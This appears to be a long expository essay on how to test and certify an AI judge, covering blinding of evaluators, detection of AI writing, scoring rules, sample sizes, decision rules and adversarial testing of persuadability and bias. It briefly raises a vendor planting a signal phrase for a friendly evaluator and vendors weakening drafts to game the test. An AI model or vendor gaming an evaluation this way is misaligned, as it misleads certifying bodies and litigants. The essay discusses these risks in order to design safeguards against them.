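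Labels also seem to affect people who need legal advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but found no significant difference when they did. None of these experiments used judicial opinions, so the size of the effect in a certification test is unknown. But the direction is fairly consistent, so an AI judge would probably do worse if evaluators knew which opinions it wrote.

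### Whether evaluators can recognise the AI

Removing the label achieves little if evaluators can recognise AI writing, but most people apparently can't. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies that asked people to tell AI content from human content. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%. Twenty experienced surgeons who read full academic manuscripts in their own field identified the author correctly 54% of the time. Training may not help much, since *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The University of Chicago Law School reported that Posner has also said AI opinions can be hard to tell from human ones.

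Some people are very good at detecting AI text, despite these averages. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to sort non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. Four people who didn't use AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI. They did about as well as guessing, yet were confident in their answers. Five people who often used AI for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

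The frequent users noticed favourite AI words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They did almost as well with two less familiar models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and with AI articles paraphrased or rewritten to sound human. But one of the five caught only 5 of the 30 o1-pro articles and none of the rewritten ones, so a skilled detector can fail suddenly when the models change. By late 2026 developers had replaced all the models in the study.

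The two sets of results are compatible. Most of the studies Ramos reviewed didn't select frequent AI users. He also based his margins of error on the number of readers, so when a study had very few readers, their accuracy could hardly ever count as clearly better than chance. In one study, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result didn't count as clearly better than chance.

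The evaluators who know AI best are the hardest to blind, but they may also be the best at spotting its typical mistakes. If a certifying body excluded them, blinding would be easier, but the panel might miss more of those mistakes. The panel would also be harder to fill, since some judges already use AI at work every week.

Evaluators could also use software to identify the AI's opinions. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that three detectors were between 92% and 99% accurate on contract provisions from US securities filings, even though such writing is formulaic. Evaluators should therefore read the opinions on computers that the certifying body supplies, with no internet connection and no way to copy the text. Someone could still photograph the screen, so a supervised reading room is safer when a lot of money depends on the test.

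### Removing the clues

The easiest remedy is to give both opinions the same typeface and headings and to remove any signature or docket number. The body should also control length, as Salinas and colleagues did in their test with law professors. In the Czech experiment, the document that was about 50 words longer and gave more detail about the debt scored 4.67 for correctness, against 4.24 for the other. That gap was nearly as large as the one the labels caused.

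If the test limits the AI to three pages when it would normally write ten, the panel will have approved shorter opinions than litigants will receive, unless the same limit applies once the AI starts work. Choosing what to leave out is also part of a judge's skill, so the body should limit the AI's length and leave the human opinions as they are.

A citation to a case that doesn't exist suggests that an AI wrote the opinion, but silently deleting it would correct the AI's mistake before evaluators see it. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, lawyers graded anonymous human and AI scripts and could add notes such as "case not found". Such a note records the error but may also reveal whether a human or an AI made it. The certifying body could instead have a clerk check every citation in both opinions and replace the false ones with a neutral mark. It would report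 the false citations separately so that they still count against the AI.

People should do this checking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal board. Although it was given the correct legal analysis, it overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the human examiners found.

A neutral editor who doesn't know who wrote either opinion could go further and remove stock phrases from both. The editor would record every change and leave the facts, reasons and result alone. At half an hour per opinion, editing 300 would take 150 hours. The editor might also improve one author's work more than the other's, since a confusing paragraph gains more from editing than a clear one.

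Having an AI rewrite both opinions in one style would be faster. Paraphrasing didn't fool frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study, but that doesn't rule out this approach, because only the AI articles were paraphrased. If the human opinions also read like AI writing, evaluators can't use the familiar clues to tell them apart. Rewriting would also remove any phrase a vendor had planted as a signal to a friendly evaluator. But a rewrite that changes "may" to "must" can change who wins, so a lawyer would have to compare every rewritten opinion with the original.

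### Whether style is part of persuasion

Removing style might remove part of what the test is supposed to measure. How much it would remove depends on why evaluators prefer one opinion to another, and an experiment with fiction suggests that style can matter a great deal. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and three AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in short passages. The writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing the source. They preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the AI worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI passage 62% of the time when the AI had been trained on the author's complete works. Lay readers preferred the AI passage in both cases.

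Style matters less in an eviction order than in a literary imitation, so it should influence evaluators less. But even a much smaller effect could decide a close test, and a vendor could train its AI on the published opinions of the judges it has to beat.

The AI should arguably be free to persuade evaluators through its own style. Volokh counts persuasion by the whole opinion, and litigants will read the AI's own prose, not an editor's version. Explaining a defeat clearly and without contempt is also part of a judge's job. But an evaluator who recognises the AI's style may react to the author instead of the argument, which hiding the author is meant to prevent.

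The panel's division of labour offers a solution. The legally trained evaluators decide which result is correct, so they can read versions of the opinions in a common style. The people from the jury roll should read the opinions as written, because their comprehension questions measure how clear the writing is. A label is also less likely to affect responses to questions that have right answers.

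The body can also measure the effect of the editing. Volokh suggests comparing an AI's unedited briefs with versions that a human editor has improved, to see whether the editing still makes a difference. Here, some legal evaluators would read 30 of the pairs unedited while others read the edited versions. If the AI wins 60% of the original pairs and 45% of the edited ones, evaluators were voting for its style, the editing damaged its arguments, or chance played a part. A lawyer who compares the two versions may be able to tell whether the editing damaged the arguments.

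### Checking whether the blind held

Once all the grades are final, the certifying body should show each legal evaluator 40 of the pairs again and ask which opinion the AI wrote, how sure they are and why they think so. Without this check, a statement that evaluators couldn't identify the AI has little support. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues while grading. The sample should leave out pairs in which the human judge had AI help, because the question has no clear answer for those.

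Someone who guesses at random will get between 14 and 26 of the 40 right about 96% of the time. A score of 27 or more therefore suggests that the evaluator could tell the opinions apart, although with seven evaluators there is a 13% chance that at least one will score that high by luck. A very low score is also a warning. Ramos describes a study in which language instructors recognised machine translations only 28% of the time. An evaluator like that can tell the two kinds of text apart but mislabels them, and may favour the AI's opinions in the belief that a human wrote them.

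Suppose the county's seven legal evaluators produce these results:

| Evaluators | Correct guesses | Times they preferred the AI's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Five who guessed about as well as chance | 104 of 200 (52%) | 108 of 200 (54%) |
| Two who guessed much better | 72 of 80 (90%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All seven | 176 of 280 (63%) | 136 of 280 (49%) |

The AI does slightly better than the human judges among the five evaluators who couldn't identify it, and slightly worse on the full panel. The two who identified it may have been prejudiced, or they may be frequent AI users who noticed real mistakes, so their votes shouldn't be dropped automatically. Their written comments should help to show which explanation is right. If they marked errors of law that an outside lawyer confirms, their low opinion of the AI is evidence against it. If they mostly complained that its opinions sounded mechanical,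 the label effect is a more likely explanation.

Evaluators can also guess correctly from their grades alone. An evaluator who believes that AI writes worse opinions may guess that the AI wrote whichever one she liked less. If the human opinion is better in 70% of the pairs, she will be right 70% of the time without recognising any AI writing.

People can also favour one group of texts when there is no human author to find. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 people to pick the human-written piece from pairs of short opinion pieces. All the writers had used the same AI chatbot, but Tabach had warned some of them that software would scan their work for AI. Readers picked the warned writers' pieces 54% of the time, more often than chance would easily explain. A guess therefore counts for more when the evaluator can point to a specific clue unrelated to the opinion's quality.

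The body should decide before the test what it will do if the blind fails, because dropping evaluators after seeing their votes would let it choose the result. A reasonable rule is to publish the win rate with and without the evaluators who guessed correctly. If the two figures would lead to different decisions, as they might in the county's case, new evaluators should read the same pairs, put into a common style, before anyone issues a certificate.

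## Scoring the opinions and setting the pass mark

An evaluator who has read two unlabelled opinions can answer several questions about them, and an AI judge may do well on one and badly on another. The certifying body therefore has to choose the question, decide how many answers it needs, and set a rule that turns the answers into a pass or fail.

### What to ask the evaluators

The body could ask evaluators whether each opinion persuaded them, or which of the two is better. It could also have them score each opinion on a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an expert writes in advance, with points for each.

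The persuasion test compares how often the AI and the judges persuade, so it needs a yes or no for every opinion. Only the question about persuasion matches this test. Asking which opinion is better gives only a relative answer. Suppose both opinions evict a tenant, but the evaluator thinks the landlord's notice was invalid and the tenant should have won. Neither opinion persuaded her. If she has to say which is better, she may pick the AI's because it at least discusses the notice, and the AI then scores a win with an opinion she believes is wrong.

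Over many cases this can reverse the result. In this invented example, an evaluator answers both questions about 100 pairs:

| Which opinions persuaded her | Pairs | Pairs in which she preferred the AI's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 30 |
| Only the AI's | 12 | 12 |
| Only the human's | 18 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 54 |

The AI wins 54% of the comparisons, but its opinions persuaded her in 62 cases and the human ones in 68. The two measures can differ because she can prefer one opinion even when both persuade her or neither does. That will mostly happen when the two opinions reach the same result, which could be most of the pairs in a court where most tenants lose.

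Comparisons are still worth collecting because they show whether one opinion was clearly better when an evaluator finds both persuasive. The body should ask her whether each opinion persuades her before asking which she prefers, so that choosing a favourite doesn't influence her answers about persuasion.

### What a rubric adds

A rubric makes evaluators give reasons. If the AI loses points in thirty cases for ignoring the tenant's main defence, the vendor and the public can see what went wrong, and an outside lawyer can check whether the evaluators were right.

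It can also reduce disagreement. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on grading long legal answers, mostly in law exams. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The reliability of all 17 professors' average was 0.96. A standard formula links the two figures. If r is one grader's reliability, the average of k graders has a reliability of:

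kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.58, the average of three graders' scores would have a reliability of about 0.81, and the average of seven about 0.91. In a German mock exam, the spread between graders was 2.94 points when they had a point scheme and 5.25 when they didn't.

However, whoever writes the rubric can decide the case in advance. If the rubric gives five points for finding the notice valid, an opinion that reasonably finds it invalid loses all five. German exam law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, and Nagl recommends giving points for the argument instead of the result. Nagl also warns against counting one mistake twice. A writer who wrongly holds the notice invalid has no reason to calculate the rent owed, so a grader who has already deducted points for the holding shouldn't deduct more for the missing calculation.

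### JudgmentBench: comparisons against rubrics

Lawyers have tried both methods on the same tasks. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 assignments that resemble the work of large US law firms, such as outlining a reply brief or drafting a checklist for a share purchase. For each assignment, they instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, and generated 50 versions at each level.

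They then recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three on an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers pooled the lawyers' answers for each task and checked whether the three levels came out in the intended order. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is exactly as intended and 0 when there is no relationship. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, against 4.73 for a rubric score.

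Pooling makes the individual lawyers look more discerning than they were. In single comparisons, they preferred the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores were higher for that output 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

Lawyers often disagreed with one another too. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others who compared the same two levels on the same task, but any two of those lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. They had usually read different versions of the outputs, which may explain part of the disagreement. In the 206 cases where several lawyers scored the same output with a rubric, the reliability of their scores was moderate (0.442). These measures are too different to show whether comparing outputs or scoring them with a rubric produces more agreement.

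Much of the comparisons' success came from length. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers therefore kept the excellent outputs, generated new versions of the weaker ones that were longer than the excellent ones, and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 such pairs. The lawyers preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time in the new ones.

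If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference beyond chance. At equal length, lawyers would then have chosen the excellent output about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, so the effect may not be all bias.

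The quality levels are another weakness. "Excellent" means only that the instructions asked for a high degree of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic, but all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real opinion may be deep but imprecise. The rubrics may also have rewarded different qualities from those the instructions asked for, in which case their low correlation reflects that mismatch more than a failure to measure quality. None of the outputs was a judicial opinion, so nobody had to say which party should win.

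Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the output from the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, and they may have been less impressed by length. Still, the study gives no reason to think that long experience makes someone better at comparing legal writing, which should worry anyone planning a panel of retired judges.

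Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, supplied the study's tasks and rubrics. Snorkel AI, a data company, supported the project and recruited 40 of the lawyers. The other 11 came from two large law firms that donated their time. Harvey and Snorkel AI each had an employee among the study's co-authors. Harvey had little to gain from a finding that its rubrics did poorly, but a certifying body would want the experiment repeated on judicial opinions without a vendor's involvement.

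The evidence supports using comparisons to detect differences in quality, provided that the body controls for length, but it doesn't support dropping rubrics. A short rubric covering errors of law, invented authorities and unanswered arguments would show why an AI won or lost, while the pass or fail decision would depend on the question about persuasion.

### How many independent judgments a panel gives

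Suppose ten evaluators each compare the same ten pairs of opinions. They produce 100 judgments, but these contain less information than 100 judgments on 100 different pairs. If the AI overlooks a receipt in one case, several evaluators will mark it down for the same reason.

A correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 if two evaluators' choices on the same pair are unrelated and 1 if they always choose alike. A correlation of 0.2 is a reasonable guess for planning. At a win rate of 50%, it means two evaluators agree on 60% of pairs. Salinas and colleagues found agreement among law professors that implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 for questions applying law to facts and 0.4 for policy questions.

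Statisticians correct for the overlap by dividing the number of judgments by the design effect. With m evaluators on each case and a correlation of ρ, it is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten evaluators and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 judgments are worth about 36 independent ones. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 36), or about 16 percentage points. If the AI wins exactly half the comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

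With 100 cases and three evaluators on each, the design effect is 1.4. The 300 judgments are equivalent to about 214 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Most of the improvement comes from the additional cases. At a correlation of 0.2, no case can provide the equivalent of more than five independent judgments, so a hundred evaluators reading the same ten cases would provide fewer than 50.

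Each evaluator's own judgments are also correlated. Someone who dislikes the AI's formal tone will mark it down in case after case. The right-hand column of this table adds a small correlation of 0.05 between one evaluator's judgments on different cases:

| Design | Judgments | Margin from overlap within cases | Margin with overlap within evaluators added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, the same 10 evaluators on each | 100 | ±16 points | ±18 points |
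| 100 cases, 3 evaluators on each, from a panel of 10 | 300 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 100 cases, the same 3 evaluators on each | 300 | ±7 points | ±14 points |
| The county's 120 cases, the same 7 legal evaluators on each | 840 | ±5 points | ±10 points |

The wider margins matter if the certificate is meant to show more than that these particular evaluators liked the AI. If the same three evaluators read everything, one person's taste affects a third of the result. The body should therefore share the reading among many evaluators, and it should estimate both correlations in a small trial before deciding how many cases to buy.

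### How much worse the AI may be and still pass

No test can prove that an AI is exactly as persuasive as the average judge, but passing any AI whose win rate isn't significantly below 50% would make small tests easier to pass than large ones. With ten evaluators and ten cases, an AI that won 35% of comparisons would pass, because the margin of error is 16 points.

Medical researchers who compare a cheaper drug with an established one avoid this problem with a non-inferiority margin. Here, the margin is the largest allowed shortfall from the human baseline, and the vendor has to show that the AI's shortfall is no larger. A small test then makes it harder for the AI to pass, because an imprecise result can't rule out a large shortfall.

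With a margin of 5 points on the win rate, the test has to show that the AI's true win rate is above 45%. The number of cases follows in four steps:

1. An AI whose true win rate is only 45% should pass at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test, and it contributes the figure 1.645.
2. An AI whose true win rate is 50% should pass 80% of the time. This is 80% power, and it contributes the figure 0.84.
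3. The test then needs (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 618 independent judgments.
4. With three evaluators on each case, the design effect of 1.4 raises this to about 866 judgments, or about 290 cases.

In a test of that size, the AI would pass if it won about 48.3% of the comparisons or more. The number of cases needed changes with the margin and the number of evaluators:

| Evaluators on each case | Cases for a 5-point margin | Cases for a 10-point margin |
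|---|---|---|
| 1 | 618 | 155 |
| 3 | 290 | 72 |
| 7 | 194 | 49 |

Using one evaluator for each case takes the least reading. At half an hour per pair, a test with a 5-point margin would take about 310 hours, compared with 680 hours for seven evaluators on each case. But using one evaluator needs three times as many court files, and nobody would catch that evaluator's mistakes. All these numbers would be higher if each evaluator's scores were correlated across cases.

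The county plans too few cases for a 5-point margin. With 120 cases and seven legal evaluators on each, an AI exactly as good as the human judges would pass only about 62% of the time, before allowing for correlation within evaluators. The county could add about 75 cases, widen the margin, or accept that it will often reject an AI that deserves to pass.

The size of the margin is a value judgment, and the body has to state which scale it uses. A win rate of 45% means evaluators preferred the human opinion in the other 55% of cases, a gap of ten points. A 5-point margin on persuasion is stricter. If human opinions persuaded evaluators in 68% of cases, it would allow the AI's opinions to do so in 63%. In a court with 20,000 cases a year, that is 1,000 more opinions that would leave an evaluator unconvinced. If exactly one of the two opinions persuades the evaluator in about 30% of pairs, as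 in the invented example, testing for the 5-point margin takes about 350 cases with three evaluators on each.

Whether faster and cheaper decisions are worth that loss depends on how long people now wait and how much a wrong decision harms them. A wider margin might be acceptable for small refunds than for evictions. The vendor shouldn't set the margin, because a generous one is the easiest way to get a weak product passed.

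### When a majority is wiser than its members

The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, seems to justify trusting a panel whose members are individually unreliable. It assumes that a question has a correct answer and that evaluators decide independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one-half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. When each evaluator is right 60% of the time, the majority on a panel of nine is right about 73% of the time, and on a panel of 99 about 98% of the time. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of nine is right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel does worse.

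Hasday applies the theorem to the AI judge itself. He argues that an AI that reliably reproduced the decision most qualified judges would reach would have a reasonable claim to be more accurate than a single judge, because each litigant would in effect get the majority's answer. This argument and the case for a panel both depend on the judges making their mistakes independently.

Lawyers who studied the same doctrines from the same books will make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each of nine evaluators is right 90% of the time in half of the cases but only 30% of the time in the other half, because those cases depend on a rule that changed after the evaluators left law school. Each evaluator is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right in only about 55% of cases, so the panel is less accurate than a single member.

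*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in a panel of nine AI models from seven model families, all now superseded. The models answered short reasoning questions that 100 people had also answered, and Kohli treated the people's majority answer as correct. In the main experiment, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models therefore provided only about 2.2 independent votes, which is nine divided by the design effect (1 + 8 × 0.391).

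The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time. If the models had made errors at the same individual rates but independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Smarter ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

People did better on the same kinds of question. Kohli estimated that ten people provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. But they were ordinary survey workers, and judges on a panel from one state share much more of their training. Nobody appears to have made the same estimate for judges reading opinions.

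JudgmentBench shows both the value and the limits of pooling. It collected about 17 comparisons for each task and pair of levels. If these had been independent and each had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the theorem predicts that the majority would have favoured it about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons came close, putting the two levels in the intended order in 82 of 90 cases (91%). However, the lawyers mostly read different texts, while a certification panel reads the same ones. Length also accounted for much of the agreement, and when evaluators share a preference for longer opinions, a bigger panel reflects that preference more reliably.

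Members of a panel that mixes judges, lawyers for both sides and an academic should make fewer of the same errors. For the same reason, a unanimous vote from seven people with similar careers deserves less confidence than it seems to.

### Turning the answers into a verdict

Volokh leaves the decision rule open, but the choice matters, because different rules can pass and fail the same AI on the same grades.

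Averaging scores gives extra influence to evaluators with extreme views. Suppose six of seven evaluators give the AI 7 out of 10 and the human judges 6, while the seventh gives the AI 0 and the humans 10. The AI's average is 6.0 and the humans' is 6.6, so the AI loses even though six of the seven preferred it. The average can't be used to tell whether the seventh evaluator is prejudiced or is the only one who noticed a fatal mistake.

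A majority vote in each case limits the influence of any one evaluator, but it exaggerates small differences. If each of seven evaluators has a 45% chance of choosing the AI's opinion and they choose independently, the AI will win only 39% of cases. A body that counts majorities therefore can't use a margin calculated for individual judgments. Majorities also ignore strength of feeling, since four evaluators with a slight preference for the AI can outvote three who think it made a serious error.

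Counting votes issue by issue can contradict the panel's view of who should win. Suppose a landlord wins only if the notice was valid and the rent was owed. Three of seven evaluators accept both points, two accept only the notice, and two accept only the debt. Five of the seven accept each point, so an issue-by-issue count would favour an opinion for the landlord, yet four of the seven think the tenant should win. The persuasion test concerns the result, so the body should count views on the result and use the votes on issues only to explain them.

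A supermajority protects litigants better against a bad AI but rejects more good ones. Suppose each evaluator casts one vote on the certificate after reading all the cases. Each has an 80% chance of voting for an AI that deserves to pass and a 30% chance of voting for one that doesn't. If they vote independently, the results are:

| Votes needed out of seven | Chance that a good AI passes | Chance that a bad AI passes |
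|---|---|---|
| Four | 97% | 13% |
| Five | 85% | 3% |
| Six | 58% | 0.4% |
| Seven | 21% | 0.02% |

Five votes look like a fair compromise here, but shared errors would make a bad AI more likely to pass than these figures suggest.

Pooling all the judgments and testing the win rate against the margin uses more information than taking a single vote from each evaluator, but it lets a few enthusiasts decide the result. If five evaluators choose the AI's opinion 40% of the time and two choose it 80% of the time, the pooled win rate is 51%. The body could require both that the pooled rate pass the test and that a majority of evaluators each find the AI about as persuasive as the human judges. The extra condition will also block some good systems, so the body should include it when calculating the test's power.

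### A cap on grave errors

None of these rules stops an AI from making up for a disastrous opinion with several good ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores from the Polish appeal-board exam mentioned earlier. The official committee failed all three AI-written judgments, with 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, for faults that included citing nonexistent legal provisions. The AI grader, which had the committee's criteria, gave the same judgments between 85 and 90 points. Much better models have since replaced the ones that wrote the judgments, but the gap shows how generously a grader can apply a list of criteria to a judgment that experts consider unacceptable.

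The body can guard against this with a separate limit on grave errors. It should define them narrowly before the test, for example as:

- relying on a statute or case that doesn't exist for a point that decides the case;
- overlooking a binding rule that would reverse the result;
- ordering something that the court has no power to order;
- deciding against the wrong party because of a confusion of names or documents.

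As Nagl notes, examiners disagree about which errors should be enough to fail an answer, and nobody has tested whether failing answers for a single such error would have caught the Polish failures. Two legal evaluators should therefore mark the error independently, and an outside lawyer who doesn't know who wrote the opinion should confirm it from the file. The human opinions need the same scrutiny, because judges make grave errors too.

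Suppose the county fails any AI with more than two grave errors in 120 cases. An AI that makes such errors in 5% of its cases would stay within the limit only about 6% of the time, but an AI that makes them in 1% of its cases would do so 88% of the time. The limit is therefore unlikely to detect an AI that makes grave errors only rarely. Even an AI with no grave errors in 120 cases could plausibly make them in up to 2.5% of cases, or 500 times a year in a court that hears 20,000 cases a year. To show that the true rate was below one in 500, the body would need about 1,500 cases without a grave error.

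A direct comparison with the human judges is just as imprecise. Suppose the AI makes four grave errors and the judges make two. Even if both were equally careful, a split at least this unfavourable to the AI would occur about a third of the time. A small excess of errors by the AI should therefore lead to a closer look at those opinions, not an automatic failure.

### Fixing the rule before the test

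In the earlier county example, the AI won 48% of the comparisons by simple count and 53% after weighting each type of case by its share of the docket. With a pass mark of 50%, anyone who chose between the two figures after seeing them would decide whether the AI passed. They could do this without being dishonest, because there are good arguments for many scoring rules and people tend to be convinced by the ones that suit them.

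More options also mean more false passes. If a bad AI has a 5% chance of passing under each of four independent rules, it has about a 19% chance of passing at least one. Real scoring rules overlap, so the increase is smaller, but the risk would still be higher than the 5% stated on the certificate. Even a fixed rule controls the risk only for a single attempt, because a vendor that retakes the test gets another chance at a false pass each time.

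The body should therefore publish a dated plan before evaluators read anything. It should contain:

- the exact questions, and which answer decides the result;
- the number of cases and evaluators, and the correlations behind those numbers;
- the weights for different types of case;
- the margin, the pass mark and any majority requirement;
- the definition of a grave error and the cap;
- what happens to ties, missing grades and evaluators who drop out.

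Some problems will appear only during grading. For example, evaluators may discover that a criterion penalises opinions that correctly follow a recent change in the law. For exams, Nagl recommends correcting the rubric in a new version, recording the change, and regrading every answer that the old version affected. A certifying body can do the same, as long as whoever approves the correction doesn't yet know which opinions are the AI's or how the change would affect its score.

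## Using adversarial reviewers

The evaluators in a certification test only read and vote. They have about half an hour for each pair of opinions, and nobody has the job of telling them what they missed. In a real dispute, the losing side's lawyer does that. An adversarial reviewer, or critic, would do it in the test but would not vote.

The Polish appeal-board exam suggests that even experts could use an adversarial reviewer's help. Karp and colleagues report that the AI-written judgments at first struck the official examiners as legally sound. After reading them closely, the examiners gave all three judgments zero out of 30 points for their use of legal provisions. An evaluator with 149 more pairs to read may never read that closely.

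### What critics could do

A critic can attack a single opinion, as a lawyer for the losing party would on appeal. The critic checks whether each cited case supports the point, compares the stated facts with the court file, and lists the arguments the opinion left out. This is especially useful for the county's eviction test, where the legal evaluators read the full file in only 20 cases. A critic who has read every file can point them to the page with the tenant's text message about the boiler.

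A critic can also write the strongest possible opinion for the opposite result. If the AI and the human judge disagree, the evaluators already have an opinion for each side. But where most tenants lose, both will often find for the landlord, and the evaluators won't see how good an opinion for the tenant could be. An outside lawyer should write that opinion, perhaps in 20 of these cases. The AI judge that Volokh imagines drafts an opinion for each side before choosing one, and the certifying body could ask for the rejected draft, but the vendor would have a reason to make it weak. If the lawyer's opinion persuades most evaluators, someone should reread the file, because the AI and the judge may have made the same mistake. The opinion's success shouldn't automatically count against either of them, because a skilled writer can make both results convincing in a close case.

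Other critics would attack the AI judge itself. They would alter details of a case file that shouldn't matter, such as a party's name, the order of the arguments or the quality of a lawyer's writing, and check whether the ruling flips.

### How easily a better advocate can sway an AI judge

A judge must be open to argument, but one who always sides with the better lawyer isn't deciding the case on its merits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how readily argument swayed 20 AI judge set-ups. They used 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. In each of 24,000 trials, an AI judge read a summary of the facts and one argument from each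 side, written by two different advocates, and picked a winner.

The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would side with each advocate about half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, the judge's persuadability is:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. If one wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 0.25.

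Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland Gazette, warns that an AI that is too easily persuaded would favour whoever can afford the best advocate. In an eviction court, that is usually the landlord. Suttle adds that nobody knows whether human judges are harder to sway, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

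Some of this persuadability may be desirable. When an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, the copy that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. So the AI judges were responding at least partly to substance. But they may also have responded to things that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and neither gave the lowest rating to the advocate that the AI judges found weakest.

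A low persuadability score can also be a bad sign. The least persuadable set-up, a small OpenAI model with minimal reasoning, changed its ruling in 58% of trials when the researchers merely reversed the order of the two sides, compared with 11% for the steadiest models. It was probably close to guessing. A certifying body should therefore test for both persuadability and sensitivity to order.

These were hard appeals in summary form, so the body would have to test its own candidate on ordinary files. It could have a strong and a weak lawyer each write for both sides in 100 eviction cases. The AI would decide each case twice, once with the strong lawyer representing the tenant and once the landlord. A human judge would remember the case the second time, so the body would randomly assign the two versions to different judges. With 200 human rulings, the strong lawyer's win rate would have a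 margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to show whether the AI is much easier to sway than the judges it would replace.

### Cases that differ only in who the parties are

Volokh proposes a similar check for prejudice, which he calls "impartiality by testing". The AI decides two cases that are identical except for a witness's demographic traits, and it must have no memory of the first when it decides the second. If the results differ, the program has to explain why. If the explanation doesn't persuade the evaluators, the developers change the program. Nobody can reliably test a human judge this way, so an AI judge's prejudices may be easier to find.

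The explanation is the weakest part of the procedure, because an AI built to persuade may be able to justify almost any difference. Counting the differences is safer, but a single difference proves little, since an AI may decide the same file differently on different days. When the models in Suttle and Lillis's study had no arguments to read, they gave their most common answer in 71% to 97% of trials.

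The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose a critic runs 200 pairs of files that differ only in the tenant's name. The ruling changes in 20 pairs, and in 15 of those the tenant with the foreign-sounding name loses. If the name had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. However, a critic who tests twenty traits that don't affect the ruling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the body should repeat the test on new files whenever a result looks suspicious.

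Removing names from the files wouldn't be enough. Volokh notes that an AI may react to qualities that often go with race or sex, such as a person's accent. In a paper file, a tenant's address or spelling could have the same effect, so critics should vary those too.

### Who may test the AI judge

Outsiders will think of tests that the official critics don't. Volokh points out that if anyone could run the AI judge on invented cases, an advocacy group that suspected bias could test for it instead of asking the government to do so. But litigants could use the same access to try thousands of versions of their court filings until one triggered a fault in their favour. Wealthy parties already do something similar when they rehearse in front of mock juries. Volokh leaves open how much access the public should have.

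A limit on queries doesn't solve the problem by itself. If one rewording in 500 triggers a fault, a landlord with 20 queries has about a 4% chance of finding it, while one with 5,000 queries almost certainly will. But the test of tenants' names needed 400 queries, so a limit that stops the landlord would also stop a tenants' group. The main options are:

| Type of access | What watchdogs can do | How litigants could abuse it |
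|---|---|---|
| Unlimited public access | Run any test they like | Rehearse as often as they like |
| 20 queries for each verified person | Try out a few suspicions | Pay other people for their queries |
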